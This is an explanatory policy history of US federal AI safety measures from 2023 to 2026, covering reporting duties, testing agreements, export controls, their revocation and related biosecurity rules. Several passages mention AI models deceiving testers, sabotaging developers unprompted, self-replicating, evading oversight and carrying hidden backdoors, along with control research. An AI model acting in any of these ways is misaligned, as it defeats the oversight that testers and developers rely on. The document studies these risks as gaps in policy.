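Section 4.3 was the order's clearest attempt to turn voluntary guidance into binding rules. The Secretary of Homeland Security had 180 days to incorporate NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure owners and operators. Within another 240 days, the national security adviser and the White House budget director were to coordinate work by agencies "to mandate such guidelines, or appropriate portions thereof". Biden could only encourage independent regulators, over which presidents have less control, to consider doing the same.

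If every office had used all the time it was allowed, the second deadline would have fallen on 23 December 2024, four weeks before Trump rescinded the order. Each agency would also have needed its own statutory authority to regulate its industry. The rules would have governed how a power company uses AI, without requiring AI developers to make their models less capable of attacking power companies.

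### Synthetic content

The order dealt with deception mainly through labels, as the July commitments had. Section 4.5 gave the Commerce Secretary 240 days to report on ways to trace where content came from, label and detect AI-generated material, and prevent models from producing sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. The department then had 180 days to write guidance, and the White House budget office had another 180 days to tell agencies how to label their own content.

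The order's definition of synthetic content included text, which the companies' detailed promise on watermarks had left out. But its provisions on synthetic content imposed duties only on agencies. Companies did not have to label their output, although the officials who write federal purchasing rules were to consider taking the guidance into account. If each step had taken as long as the order allowed, the instructions to agencies would have arrived in June 2025, five months after the order was rescinded. None of the work on synthetic content involved measuring how well a model could persuade people.

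### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Opponents argued that Biden had used a law meant for increasing production to supervise an industry. In February 2024, the attorneys general of 20 states told the Commerce Secretary that the reporting system lacked legal authority. Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the House hearing, agreed and called the use of the act "quite frankly, illegal". She argued that the act was meant for wars and temporary emergencies, whereas AI was here to stay, so the new power had no natural end.

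Chilson made the most careful version of the case, recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability transcript. He argued that the act exists to protect the supply of goods and services for national defence, and that the supply of AI was not under threat, since the United States led the world in it. Even if there had been a shortage, he said, collecting reports would not produce any more AI. He added that Congress was considering 28 AI bills, and that the act did not allow the president to "skip ahead" of it. He also argued that a later president could apply the same reasoning to any new technology. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* raised a related concern, that companies might invest less if they saw the act as a business risk.

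The order's defenders at the hearing mostly gave a political answer. Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that the sitting Congress had enacted only 31 laws, half of them to name post offices, and that the president had to act because Congress would not. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution also said that Biden had turned to the act because Congress had not legislated. This is a reasonable defence of Biden's motives but a poor legal argument. Truman also thought the country needed him to seize the steel mills, and the Supreme Court still returned them to their owners.

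Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Biden relied on the information-gathering power in Title VII of the Defense Production Act. He did not use Title I, which lets the president force companies to accept and prioritise contracts. The Commerce Department has used the information-gathering power for decades to survey industries, and its Bureau of Industry and Security tells companies that section 705 of the act requires them to respond. In a letter to companies, the bureau said it had conducted more than 60 industrial surveys since 1986 and had worked with industries including rocket propulsion, semiconductors and healthcare. In November 2026, Newsroom America reported plans to survey about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to industrial 3D printing.

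These surveys weaken Chilson's first two arguments. A survey of rocket makers also produces no rockets, but officials use it to learn what the industry can supply, and they may need to ask before they know whether there is a shortage. Mace's point about war is weaker still, because the act's definition of national defence includes homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, as Morrison Foerster noted.

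But the order asked for more than a typical survey does. The bureau's surveys study the condition of an industry, and it publishes the answers only in aggregate. Biden wanted continuing reports from a handful of companies about individual products, including some they had not yet built. His stated purpose was to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". Information about the security of model weights serves that purpose well, because the armed forces cannot depend on a model whose weights a foreign government could steal or alter. It is less clear how the supply of AI depends on whether a chatbot could help a terrorist grow a pathogen. The government probably had the power to question AI companies, but the critics had a point about questions like this one, which concern protecting the public from AI.

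Critics also doubted that the government could keep the answers safe. Mace cited a warning by John Villasenor of Brookings that the reports could become a "target list" for foreign hackers, and she recalled that someone had broken into the Commerce Secretary's email account the year before. The act treats survey answers as confidential, and the Bureau of Industry and Security told companies that their answers are exempt from public records requests, but these protections do nothing to stop a foreign intelligence service. The risk was real, since the reports would describe how each company guarded its weights, but it was a better reason to improve the department's security than to leave officials uninformed.

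Trump rescinded the order before the courts settled the matter. In February 2026, his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to invoke the same act, the Defense Production Act, unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms for using its models. The company feared those terms would allow autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth probably had the act's Title I powers in mind, and called them far more coercive than the reporting duty that Republicans had condemned as overreach. He added that Biden's order had made it harder for an AI company to argue that the act did not apply to AI.

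## Testing agreements, proposed rules and the 2024 security memorandum

In the fifteen months between Executive Order 14110 and the end of Biden's term, the Commerce Department did most of the work of implementing the order. Its new US AI Safety Institute tested models with their developers' consent, while its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls and industry surveys, wrote rules that would bind companies. In an October 2024 national security memorandum, Biden told agencies which dangerous capabilities to test for.

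### The August 2024 testing agreements

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes agreements that its AI Safety Institute announced with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to the company's major new models before and after public release. The institute planned to work with the UK AI Safety Institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

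Testers with early access can find a problem while the company still has time to fix it. Access after release is also useful, because users keep finding new uses for the model, such as connecting it to hacking tools that nobody tried during testing.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described these as "non-legally binding agreements". NIST's announcement did not define a major new model, list the capabilities it would test or specify how long before release it would receive each model. A week of access would satisfy the published terms, but that is not long enough to learn much about a model's ability to help with biological weapons. The institute could offer feedback, but the company could still release the model.

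The American and British institutes published the results of joint pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December. Both sets of tests covered biological and cyber capabilities, as well as software and AI development, which bears on automated AI research. Neither covered persuasion. The institutes also examined how well the Anthropic model's safeguards worked. Outsiders could learn more from these voluntary tests than from the mandatory reports under Executive Order 14110, which the government kept confidential.

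### Draft guidance on misuse

Biden had told NIST to write guidelines for red-team testing, and it published a first draft on misuse in July 2024. The AI Alliance, an industry and research group that favours open models, sent detailed comments and later reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1, came out five days before Biden left office. The public had until 15 March to comment (NIST, 2025), so the guidance was still a draft when Trump became president.

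The guidelines are voluntary and set seven objectives for developers: to identify how people might misuse a model, plan for that misuse, protect the model from theft, measure the risk of misuse, reduce that risk before release, watch for misuse afterwards and disclose what they have done.

A developer would start before training, by looking at what similar existing models can do and how people have misused them. It would then write "threat profiles". A profile for a biological attack might describe a small group with some laboratory experience and list the steps it would need to complete, from choosing a pathogen to spreading it. The developer would mark the steps where the model could help and estimate how likely the attack was and how many people it could harm. It would also compare the model's help with that of tools the group already had, such as search engines, because the institute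 wanted to know how much risk the new model added.

Once the developer had a model to test, it could begin with cheap automated tests and move to slower, more realistic ones if the results were worrying or unclear. The institute advised testers to get the best possible performance from the model by adjusting prompts, adding software tools or training it further, because a patient attacker might otherwise discover abilities the testers had missed.

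Testers can't ethically build a real weapon, so they need a substitute task. The institute recommended choosing one at least as easy as the real attack. If a capable team can't complete it with the model's help, that is some evidence that attackers would fail at the real attack. Failure at a substitute harder than the attack would be little evidence of that.

The institute acknowledged that these methods have weaknesses. It warned that safeguards are often brittle, and a model that refuses a harmful request may comply when the user rewords it. Success in a test may not carry over to the real world, where an attacker also needs equipment and materials. Some of the necessary expertise is scarce or secret, so a company may be unable to judge its own results.

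Some of the advice was nonetheless strict. The institute recommended that a developer relying on secrecy to prevent misuse of a dangerous model "adjust or halt further development" when the risk of theft rises, until it has that risk under control. This goes further than the July 2023 commitments, in which no company promised to halt any of its work. But companies could ignore the advice without penalty.

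The second draft has new appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, according to FR Tracker, a site that republishes federal notices. No appendix covers self-replication or evasion of oversight. The institute limited the guidance to deliberate misuse and excluded accidental harm, so the guidance would not cover a model that copied itself to another server unprompted. This is hard to reconcile with the guidance's subject, dual-use foundation models, because Biden's definition of them specifically mentions models that evade human control.

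### The proposed quarterly reports

The binding duty to report had already taken effect. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline in Executive Order 14110, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. Because the survey collected information only once and Biden had asked for it "on an ongoing basis", the bureau proposed a regular reporting schedule in a notice that the Federal Register (2024) published on 11 September.

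The proposed duty would have applied to any American company, university or individual, and to anyone in the United States, who planned to train a model within the next six months using more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold set in the order. The bureau left models trained mainly on biological sequences, which had a lower threshold, to a separate survey.

The bureau also clarified the order's threshold for computing clusters by specifying that companies should calculate a cluster's speed without sparsity. This favoured the higher estimate of the threshold, about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The bureau proposed raising the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some clusters with slower networks.

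Each quarter, a covered company would have emailed the bureau a list of the large training runs and clusters it planned for the next six months. The bureau would have replied with questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to any request for clarification. A company that stopped doing such work would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop reporting.

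The questions had to cover the results of red-team tests, among other things. The bureau wanted the results of any tests on the four subjects in the order's interim list, which included self-replication. Like the order, the proposal did not require companies to run those tests. The bureau also reserved the right to ask about other risks to national security. An official could have used that right to ask whether a model had deceived its testers, which the interim list did not cover.

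The schedule would have given officials much earlier notice of training than of dangerous results. A company planning to start a training run on 1 September would have had to report it by 15 April. If it finished the model in December and released it on 5 January, its October notice would have come too early to include the final test results. The next notice would have been due on 15 January, and the company would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. Officials might not have seen the final results until mid-February, more than a month after the release.

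The proposal would have required little work from companies. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one employee.

The bureau also tried to answer the complaint that the Defense Production Act has nothing to do with AI safety. It argued that manufacturers of aircraft, satellites and security software already used AI, so the armed forces would depend on powerful models and the government had to know whether these were available, reliable and secure. This part of the argument is convincing. The bureau justified its questions about biological weapons and self-replication by saying that officials needed to know about dangerous capabilities to decide whether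 the defence industry should invest in countermeasures. This reasoning connects the questions to the act's purpose, but it would also allow the government to question almost any industry whose products an enemy might misuse.

The public comment period closed on 11 October 2024. The bureau had not finalized the rule when Trump rescinded the order it was based on, on 20 January 2025, so companies never had to file the quarterly reports, though they had answered a survey.

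### The capabilities in the 2024 memorandum

On 24 October 2024 Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, known as NSM-25, which Executive Order 14110 had called for. It runs to nearly 40 pages, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, and has a classified annex. Most of it concerns how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should adopt AI, but section 3.3 deals with testing models for danger.

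In the 2024 security memorandum, Biden gave the AI Safety Institute 180 days to pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. He named four capabilities for the tests to assess and let the institute add others.

The institute had to assess whether a model could "aid offensive cyber operations". This is broader than the 2023 order's hacking example, which described automated attacks, because it also covers a model that only helps an experienced hacker fix faulty attack code.

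The weapons criterion in Biden's memorandum was whether a model could "accelerate development of biological and/or chemical weapons". The earlier order's definition had focused on help for people without expertise, and its interim list for companies had covered only biological weapons. A model that saved a government weapons laboratory a year of work would meet the new criterion even if it gave amateurs no help. The institute's list omitted nuclear and radiological weapons because Biden assigned those risks to the Energy Department.

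The institute also had to find out whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior". Earlier instruments had dealt with autonomy only in part, by addressing models' use of software tools. The new wording covers a model that runs an online fraud for a week after a single instruction from a criminal. It could also cover a model that sabotages its developer's work without any human instruction, if "malicious" describes what the model does rather than what a user wants. Biden did not specify which he meant, and the two would need different experiments. A tester can ask a model to commit the fraud, but testing for sabotage means giving the model ordinary work and watching for behaviour that nobody requested.

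The last capability named was the ability to "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities". Neither the July 2023 commitments nor the 2023 order's lists had included anything similar. It covers only part of automated AI research, because the new models must be able to hack, help with weapons or act maliciously. A model that designs a better translation program would not count. The distinction may not matter much in practice, since a model that can build a strong general system could probably build a dangerous one, and testing for the first ability would reveal a good deal about the second.

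The list no longer included self-replication. A tester could argue that a model starting a copy of itself on a rented server is deploying another model, but it is strange to leave such a specific danger to interpretation when the two earlier lists named it. The list also omitted persuasion and evasion of oversight. The memorandum adopts the 2023 order's definitions, so evasion of oversight was still part of the definition of a dual-use foundation model, but the institute had no explicit instruction to test for it.

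### Which agency would test for what

Biden split the testing among several agencies, partly because some of it requires secret information. The deadlines below run from 24 October 2024.

| Danger | Agency | Kind of test | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four capabilities above | AI Safety Institute | Unclassified | Pursue tests of two models within 180 days |
| Offensive cyber threats | National Security Agency | Classified | Develop the ability to test within 120 days |
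| Nuclear and radiological risks | Energy Department | Classified and unclassified | Seek to develop the ability within 120 days and complete initial evaluations within 180 |
| Biological and chemical threats | Energy Department, Homeland Security and the institute | Classified | Plan within 210 days and set up a pilot project within 270 |

The Energy Department's instructions were the most detailed. It had to evaluate a frontier model's nuclear and radiological knowledge within 30 days of receiving the model, both as supplied and, where appropriate, after further training that might improve its performance. Someone who steals a model's weights can do this further training, which an ordinary chatbot user cannot.

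Every deadline in the table fell after Biden left office. The earliest deadline for having a test programme ready was 21 February 2025, a month into the next administration.

Agencies had to share their results with the institute within 30 days. At least once a year, the institute had to report to the president on what it had found, whether any risks needed fixing and how good the tests were. Biden did not require it to publish these reports. If an agency concluded that someone could use a model to harm public safety significantly, the institute was to pass the findings and any recommendations to the developer. The memorandum sets out no further steps if the developer disagrees.

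### Limits on the government's own uses

NSM-25 also restricts how agencies may use AI. Biden called for a companion document, the "Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security", that would ban some uses and attach conditions to others.

The framework's best-known ban forbids agencies from using AI to remove a human from the actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Officials may still use AI elsewhere in nuclear work, such as helping to maintain warheads. The word "informing" matters because a president who decides personally, but relies on a false warning that no human has checked, has not really kept control. The framework also bars agencies from using AI to track people solely because they exercise their constitutional rights.

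Biden set minimum conditions for "high-impact" uses, where an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision that could seriously affect security, safety or rights. Agencies have to weigh the benefits against the risks, check the quality of the data, test the system, train the people who operate it and keep monitoring it. They must also keep an annual inventory of such uses. But Biden told them to create a process for waiving the conditions when a critical mission requires it, which gives an agency under time pressure a way to avoid them.

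These limits apply to how the government uses a system, regardless of the system's capabilities. Building a model that could manage a nuclear launch without human help would not violate them, and the framework imposes no duty on the developer. Outsiders cannot enforce the limits in court because the memorandum, like most presidential directives, creates no legal rights against the government. Compliance depends on agency officials and whoever is president.

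### Why agencies had duties and companies had a choice

In NSM-25, Biden used "shall" dozens of times in his instructions to agencies, but he made the testing of company models voluntary and the institute's work "subject to private sector cooperation". Strictly, the institute had a duty only to pursue tests of two models, so it could have met that duty even if companies had refused its requests.

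Biden did not explain this choice in the memorandum. The main reason was probably legal, since the government needs a statute to compel companies, and Congress had not passed one requiring developers to submit models for testing.

If the administration had been determined to make testing compulsory, it might have found a statute to support it. In the September proposal, the bureau quoted the part of the Defense Production Act that lets the president demand information and reports. The same sentence of the Act authorises inspection of a company's "premises or property". A government lawyer could have argued that a model is property and that testing it is a form of inspection. Courts might well have rejected this argument, since Congress wrote the law with factories and records in mind, and state attorneys general were already objecting to a much milder use of it.

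There were also practical reasons to wait. Biden was telling the National Security Agency and the Energy Department to develop the ability to test models, which suggests that neither could yet do so quickly and systematically. If companies had been required to get every new model tested first, they might have waited months for testers who were not ready. Good tests also depend on the developer's help. The company can provide a version without safeguards, explain how the model works and correct a test that the model failed for a trivial reason. A company that helps only because the law requires it may do the minimum.

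Biden also wanted American developers to stay ahead of foreign ones. He warned in the memorandum that the country risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it did not adopt AI quickly, and he wanted the armed forces to use AI from the same companies whose models the institute tested. This made officials reluctant to antagonise the companies, although a duty to hand over a model for a few weeks would hardly have made the United States lose its lead.

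Voluntary testing is weak because developers can refuse it, and those with an alarming model or a tight release date have the most reason to. The August agreements covered only two companies. If a third company had built the most dangerous model of 2025, the institute could only have asked to see it.

### Export controls on model weights

A week before leaving office, the administration imposed a much stricter rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. It took effect on 13 January 2025, although companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. The bureau issued it under the Export Control Reform Act as an interim final rule, which takes effect before an agency has considered public comments.

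Most of the rule limits exports of advanced chips, but the bureau also used it to put the weights of the most advanced AI models under export control for the first time. The rule required a licence to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Officials would normally grant the licence for 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and refuse it for most other countries.

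The bureau focused on weights for two main reasons. Someone who holds them can more easily remove a model's safeguards, and they are so easy to copy that the government could probably never recover them after a single theft. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) lists chemical and biological weapons, powerful cyber operations and human rights abuses such as mass surveillance among the dangers.

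The bureau used computing power as a "reasonable proxy" for performance, so no one had to test for any of these capabilities to decide whether a model was covered. It said it would consider better measures as they became available. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ because weaker models were already stored all over the world, so controlling them would achieve little, and because government experts expected models above that level to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

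A company headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 partners could still store its weights in most countries without a licence if it took specified security measures. The bureau exempted these companies' employees from the usual restrictions on foreign nationals, so an American laboratory did not need a licence for each foreign engineer. It also put no new restrictions on using a model over the internet. A customer in Brazil could keep using an American chatbot, but a Brazilian company that wanted its own copy of the weights would probably have been refused a licence.

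The bureau did not control published weights. A developer would have needed a licence to send a powerful model to one company in Brazil, but could have posted the same model online for anyone to download. The bureau defended this exemption by arguing that open models benefit researchers and small businesses, and that no published model was known to have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The exemption was reasonable for the models of January 2025, but it was badly designed as a lasting rule because it did not depend on how dangerous a published model was.

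Published models would also have weakened the control on unpublished ones. The bureau exempted any unpublished model that took less computing to train than it would take to match the best published model on common benchmarks. If a developer had published a model as capable as one trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the effective threshold for everyone else would have risen to that level. The exemption makes sense, because nobody needs to steal a model when a better one is freely available. But a single company could have loosened the American control for all its competitors by publishing its weights, without any official deciding that this was safe.

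Of the government's measures in this period, the diffusion rule came closest to letting it block a model, but the rule could only stop weights from moving abroad. A company could still release the same model to the American public as a chatbot without permission. The control on weights never took practical effect, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, told officials not to enforce it.

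## The 2025 revocation and what stayed in place

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) cancelled it as one of 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda. In the opening section, Trump attacked diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but did not mention AI.

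Trump gave his reasons for revoking Biden's AI order three days later in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), writing that certain existing policies "act as barriers to American AI innovation". He told three advisers to review everything agencies had done under that order and identify anything that might hinder "global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those measures where the law allowed, and grant every available exemption until they had done so. Trump's order binds only agencies and names no dangerous capability.

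### What became of the reporting duty

Developers' duty to report on powerful models ended when Trump revoked Biden's order. Biden had told the Commerce Secretary to require the reports, and after the revocation no official had to ask for them. The department had not finalized its proposed quarterly reporting schedule, so no regulation kept the requirement in place.

The Defense Production Act, the legal basis for the reporting duty, still let the Commerce Department survey an industry after the revocation. Officials could probably have sent AI companies another questionnaire without a new executive order, but Trump did not ask them to in any of his 2025 orders on AI.

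Under the revoked order, the developer of Evo 2, a biological model released the month after the revocation, would probably have had to report the results of any tests for help with biological weapons. In *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security described Evo 2 as the largest model of its kind. It has 40 billion parameters, and its training took 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations, more than 22 times Biden's reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences, though far below his general threshold.

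The revocation did not cancel the August 2024 testing agreements or the July 2023 commitments, because the agreements were between the AI Safety Institute and two companies, and the commitments were companies' own promises. Trump also left the October 2024 security memorandum off his list of measures to revoke, but he told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which to rescind.

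The national emergency over hacking also continued, as Trump confirmed in a letter to the House of Representatives in March. Biden had used that emergency to seek reports on foreign customers of American cloud providers. A later president could therefore revive the cloud rules without declaring a new emergency.

### The end of the diffusion rule

The AI diffusion rule, which restricted exports of chips and model weights, was a regulation, so it remained in force after Trump revoked the order. On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Companies were due to comply with most of it two days later.

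The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argues that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". It does not mention model weights, or the weapons and cyber dangers that Biden's officials had cited as reasons to control the weights.

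A press release cannot repeal a regulation, so Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler told enforcement officials to ignore the rule while the bureau prepared a formal rescission. The bureau also promised a replacement, but Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* pointed out that the bureau gave no timeline and did not describe the new rule's contents. On the same day, the bureau warned companies about using Huawei's AI chips and about letting American chips train Chinese models. Officials still worried about which countries could obtain advanced chips. They no longer addressed the theft or export of model weights through a general rule, although the Export Control Reform Act still allowed them to restrict a particular model, as they did with Anthropic's in 2026.

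### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The centre stayed within NIST and kept its main work of making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified tests of their models.

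Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden's 2024 memorandum had also asked the same office to check whether models could carry out malicious behaviour autonomously or automate the development of other dangerous models, but Lutnick mentioned neither ability. The words "such as" leave CAISI free to test for them, but "demonstrable" steers it towards harms that somebody can already show. That is a sensible way to spend a small budget, but it works badly for self-replication, because officials would want to know that a model was close to copying itself before it had done so.

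CAISI also has to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in the AI systems of foreign adversaries. A backdoor is a hidden feature that makes a model behave differently in response to a certain trigger. Hopkins described how a foreign government might use one. A model could give harmless answers throughout a biosecurity test, then secretly change a scientist's instructions after release so that the laboratory made a dangerous pathogen. This is close to what Biden had called evasion of human control through deception. But Lutnick's instruction covers only adversaries' systems, so it would not apply to an American model that deceived its testers.

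Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published a statement welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, described the change as a pivot from reducing long-term risk to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Each had a point. A company submitting a new model for biological or cyber tests would have noticed little difference. But Lutnick also made CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" in government and asked it to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. An office with those jobs may find it awkward to publish alarming results about an American product.

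### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), consists mostly of recommendations to agencies. *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, describes it as a set of nonbinding policy goals.

The plan's passage on frontier models warns of new risks "in the near future" from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It restores the nuclear and radiological dangers missing from CAISI's mission statement and adds explosives, which earlier instruments had not named. CAISI would test for these risks "in partnership with" developers, with help from agencies with the right expertise. The plan does not require companies to submit models or report results, and it gives officials no way to delay a release.

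The administration justified the tests partly as intelligence work. Because American companies lead, it reasoned, the risks in their models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. This is a good argument for testing American models thoroughly, and also for making the tests compulsory, since a preview that left out the most alarming models would be of limited use. The White House did not draw that second conclusion.

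The plan concentrates on defence against hacking. It recommends a centre where operators of critical infrastructure can share information about AI threats, guidance for companies on flaws specific to AI systems, and better preparation for AI failures. It leaves the decision whether to publish a model's weights "fundamentally up to the developer", but encourages open models because start-ups and researchers can adapt them and they might become global standards.

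The plan could also weaken the July 2023 commitments. It recommends reviewing Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden to make sure that they do not rely on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". The commission was the federal agency best placed to act against a company that broke its promises to test for dangerous capabilities, but the recommendation gave its lawyers a reason to avoid an untested case of that kind.

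### Evasion of oversight as a research problem

The plan addresses evasion of oversight indirectly, in a section on interpretability, control and robustness, but does not list it among the national security risks. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, and control research looks for ways to keep a model within limits even if it misbehaves. The White House recommended that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, lead a development programme in these areas. It also recommended an event at which academics would probe AI systems for weaknesses.

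The stated reason was reliability. Developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes it hard to use AI in defence, where lives are at stake. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* summarised the section in the same way. The research could still help with the older worry about deceptive models, because a method that exposed a model's hidden reasoning would be useful for both problems. But the plan only funds research. It does not task CAISI with checking whether any existing model hides its behaviour from its developer.

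Here is how the lists of dangers changed in nine months:

| Capability | Security memorandum, October 2024 | CAISI mission, June 2025 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift | All four kinds, divided among agencies | Biological and chemical | All four kinds, plus explosives |
| Offensive cyber capability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Persuasion | No | Only as foreign influence | Only as foreign influence and political bias |
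| Autonomy | Yes, if malicious | Not named | Not named |
| Self-replication | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Evasion of oversight | Only in the definition it borrowed | Only as covert behaviour in foreign models | As in the CAISI mission, plus control research |
| Automated AI research | In part | Not named | Not named |

Biden had left self-replication out of the tests in his memorandum before Trump revoked the 2023 order. By the end of Biden's term, it remained mainly in that order's reporting list and in survey questions the Commerce Department had proposed, and the revocation ended both. Automated AI research, which only Biden's memorandum had named, is missing from both 2025 documents. An Insurance Journal opinion article, *'AI Action Plan' Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025), criticised the plan for ignoring AI that might match or exceed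 general human ability, even though the plan acknowledged that nobody fully understands how current models work.

### Binding rules for biology

Trump was much more willing to impose binding conditions on biologists than on AI developers. On 5 May 2025 he issued Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, against "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. The order never mentions AI, but it is relevant to CBRN uplift because it also covers the sale of synthetic DNA, which an attacker may need even with a model's help.

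Federal policy on nucleic acid screening had been getting stricter for years. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the government first issued guidance in 2010 as a voluntary "best practice" for suppliers. Biden's AI order made screening a condition of federal life-science funding. The resulting framework, described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, covered both synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make it.

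Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days and added penalties. Every federal life-science grant or contract would have to state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay, which makes it easier to sue a recipient that lies about complying. An institution that broke the rules could lose its current funding immediately and become ineligible for new grants for up to five years. The president can do this without a new statute because the government is setting terms for its own money. For laboratories without federal funding, he asked officials for a strategy and for draft legislation to fill any gaps in their authority.

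The AI Action Plan endorsed the same approach two months later, recommending enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It also recommended a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. Hopkins explained that this matters because a buyer can split a dangerous sequence into fragments and order each from a different company, none of which can see that the pieces fit together. She wanted a third party to run a database that could spot such orders without showing companies one another's sales.

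Officials missed the 90-day deadline of 3 August 2025 by fifteen months. In June 2026, more than 400 days after the order, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) asked the White House whether a new framework existed. A separate policy restricting high-risk research appeared that July. Cobb (2026) reported in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that it replaced a limited list of regulated pathogens with an approach based on the possible consequences of the research.

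The screening policy finally came out on 5 November 2026. It requires federally funded researchers to buy from government-approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen their orders, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which drew on a report in *Science*. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but noted that it covers only sequences of 50 base pairs or more, so an attacker might assemble a dangerous sequence from shorter pieces. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said it does not cover the many benchtop machines already in laboratories. The policy also leaves out anyone without federal funding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argued that only Congress could close that gap.

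These weaknesses matter because a terrorist is unlikely to seek federal funding. Even so, by the end of 2026 a biologist could lose five years of funding for buying DNA from the wrong supplier, while these policies placed no comparable duty on the developer of a model that helped design the sequence.

### Persuasion as bias and propaganda

Biden's officials had dealt with deception mostly by promoting labels for AI-generated content. Trump's officials treated government action against misinformation as a danger, and the AI Action Plan recommends deleting references to misinformation from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Federal concern about influence over public opinion narrowed to political bias in models the government buys and propaganda in Chinese models.

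On the day the plan came out, Trump addressed AI bias through Executive Order 14319, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). His examples included an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. Agencies may buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. New contracts must contain these conditions, and a vendor that fails to correct a breach must pay to remove its model. The vendor can meet the neutrality condition by disclosing the model's instructions or other documents, and agencies should avoid demanding its weights. Trump allowed exceptions for national security systems.

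The order barely addresses persuasion as a capability. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model "unless those judgments are prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A campaign worker could therefore ask a compliant model for the most effective message to discourage each of a million voters, and neither the request nor the model's skill would violate the neutrality condition. A model with a deliberately built-in partisan slant could violate the condition even if it persuaded nobody.

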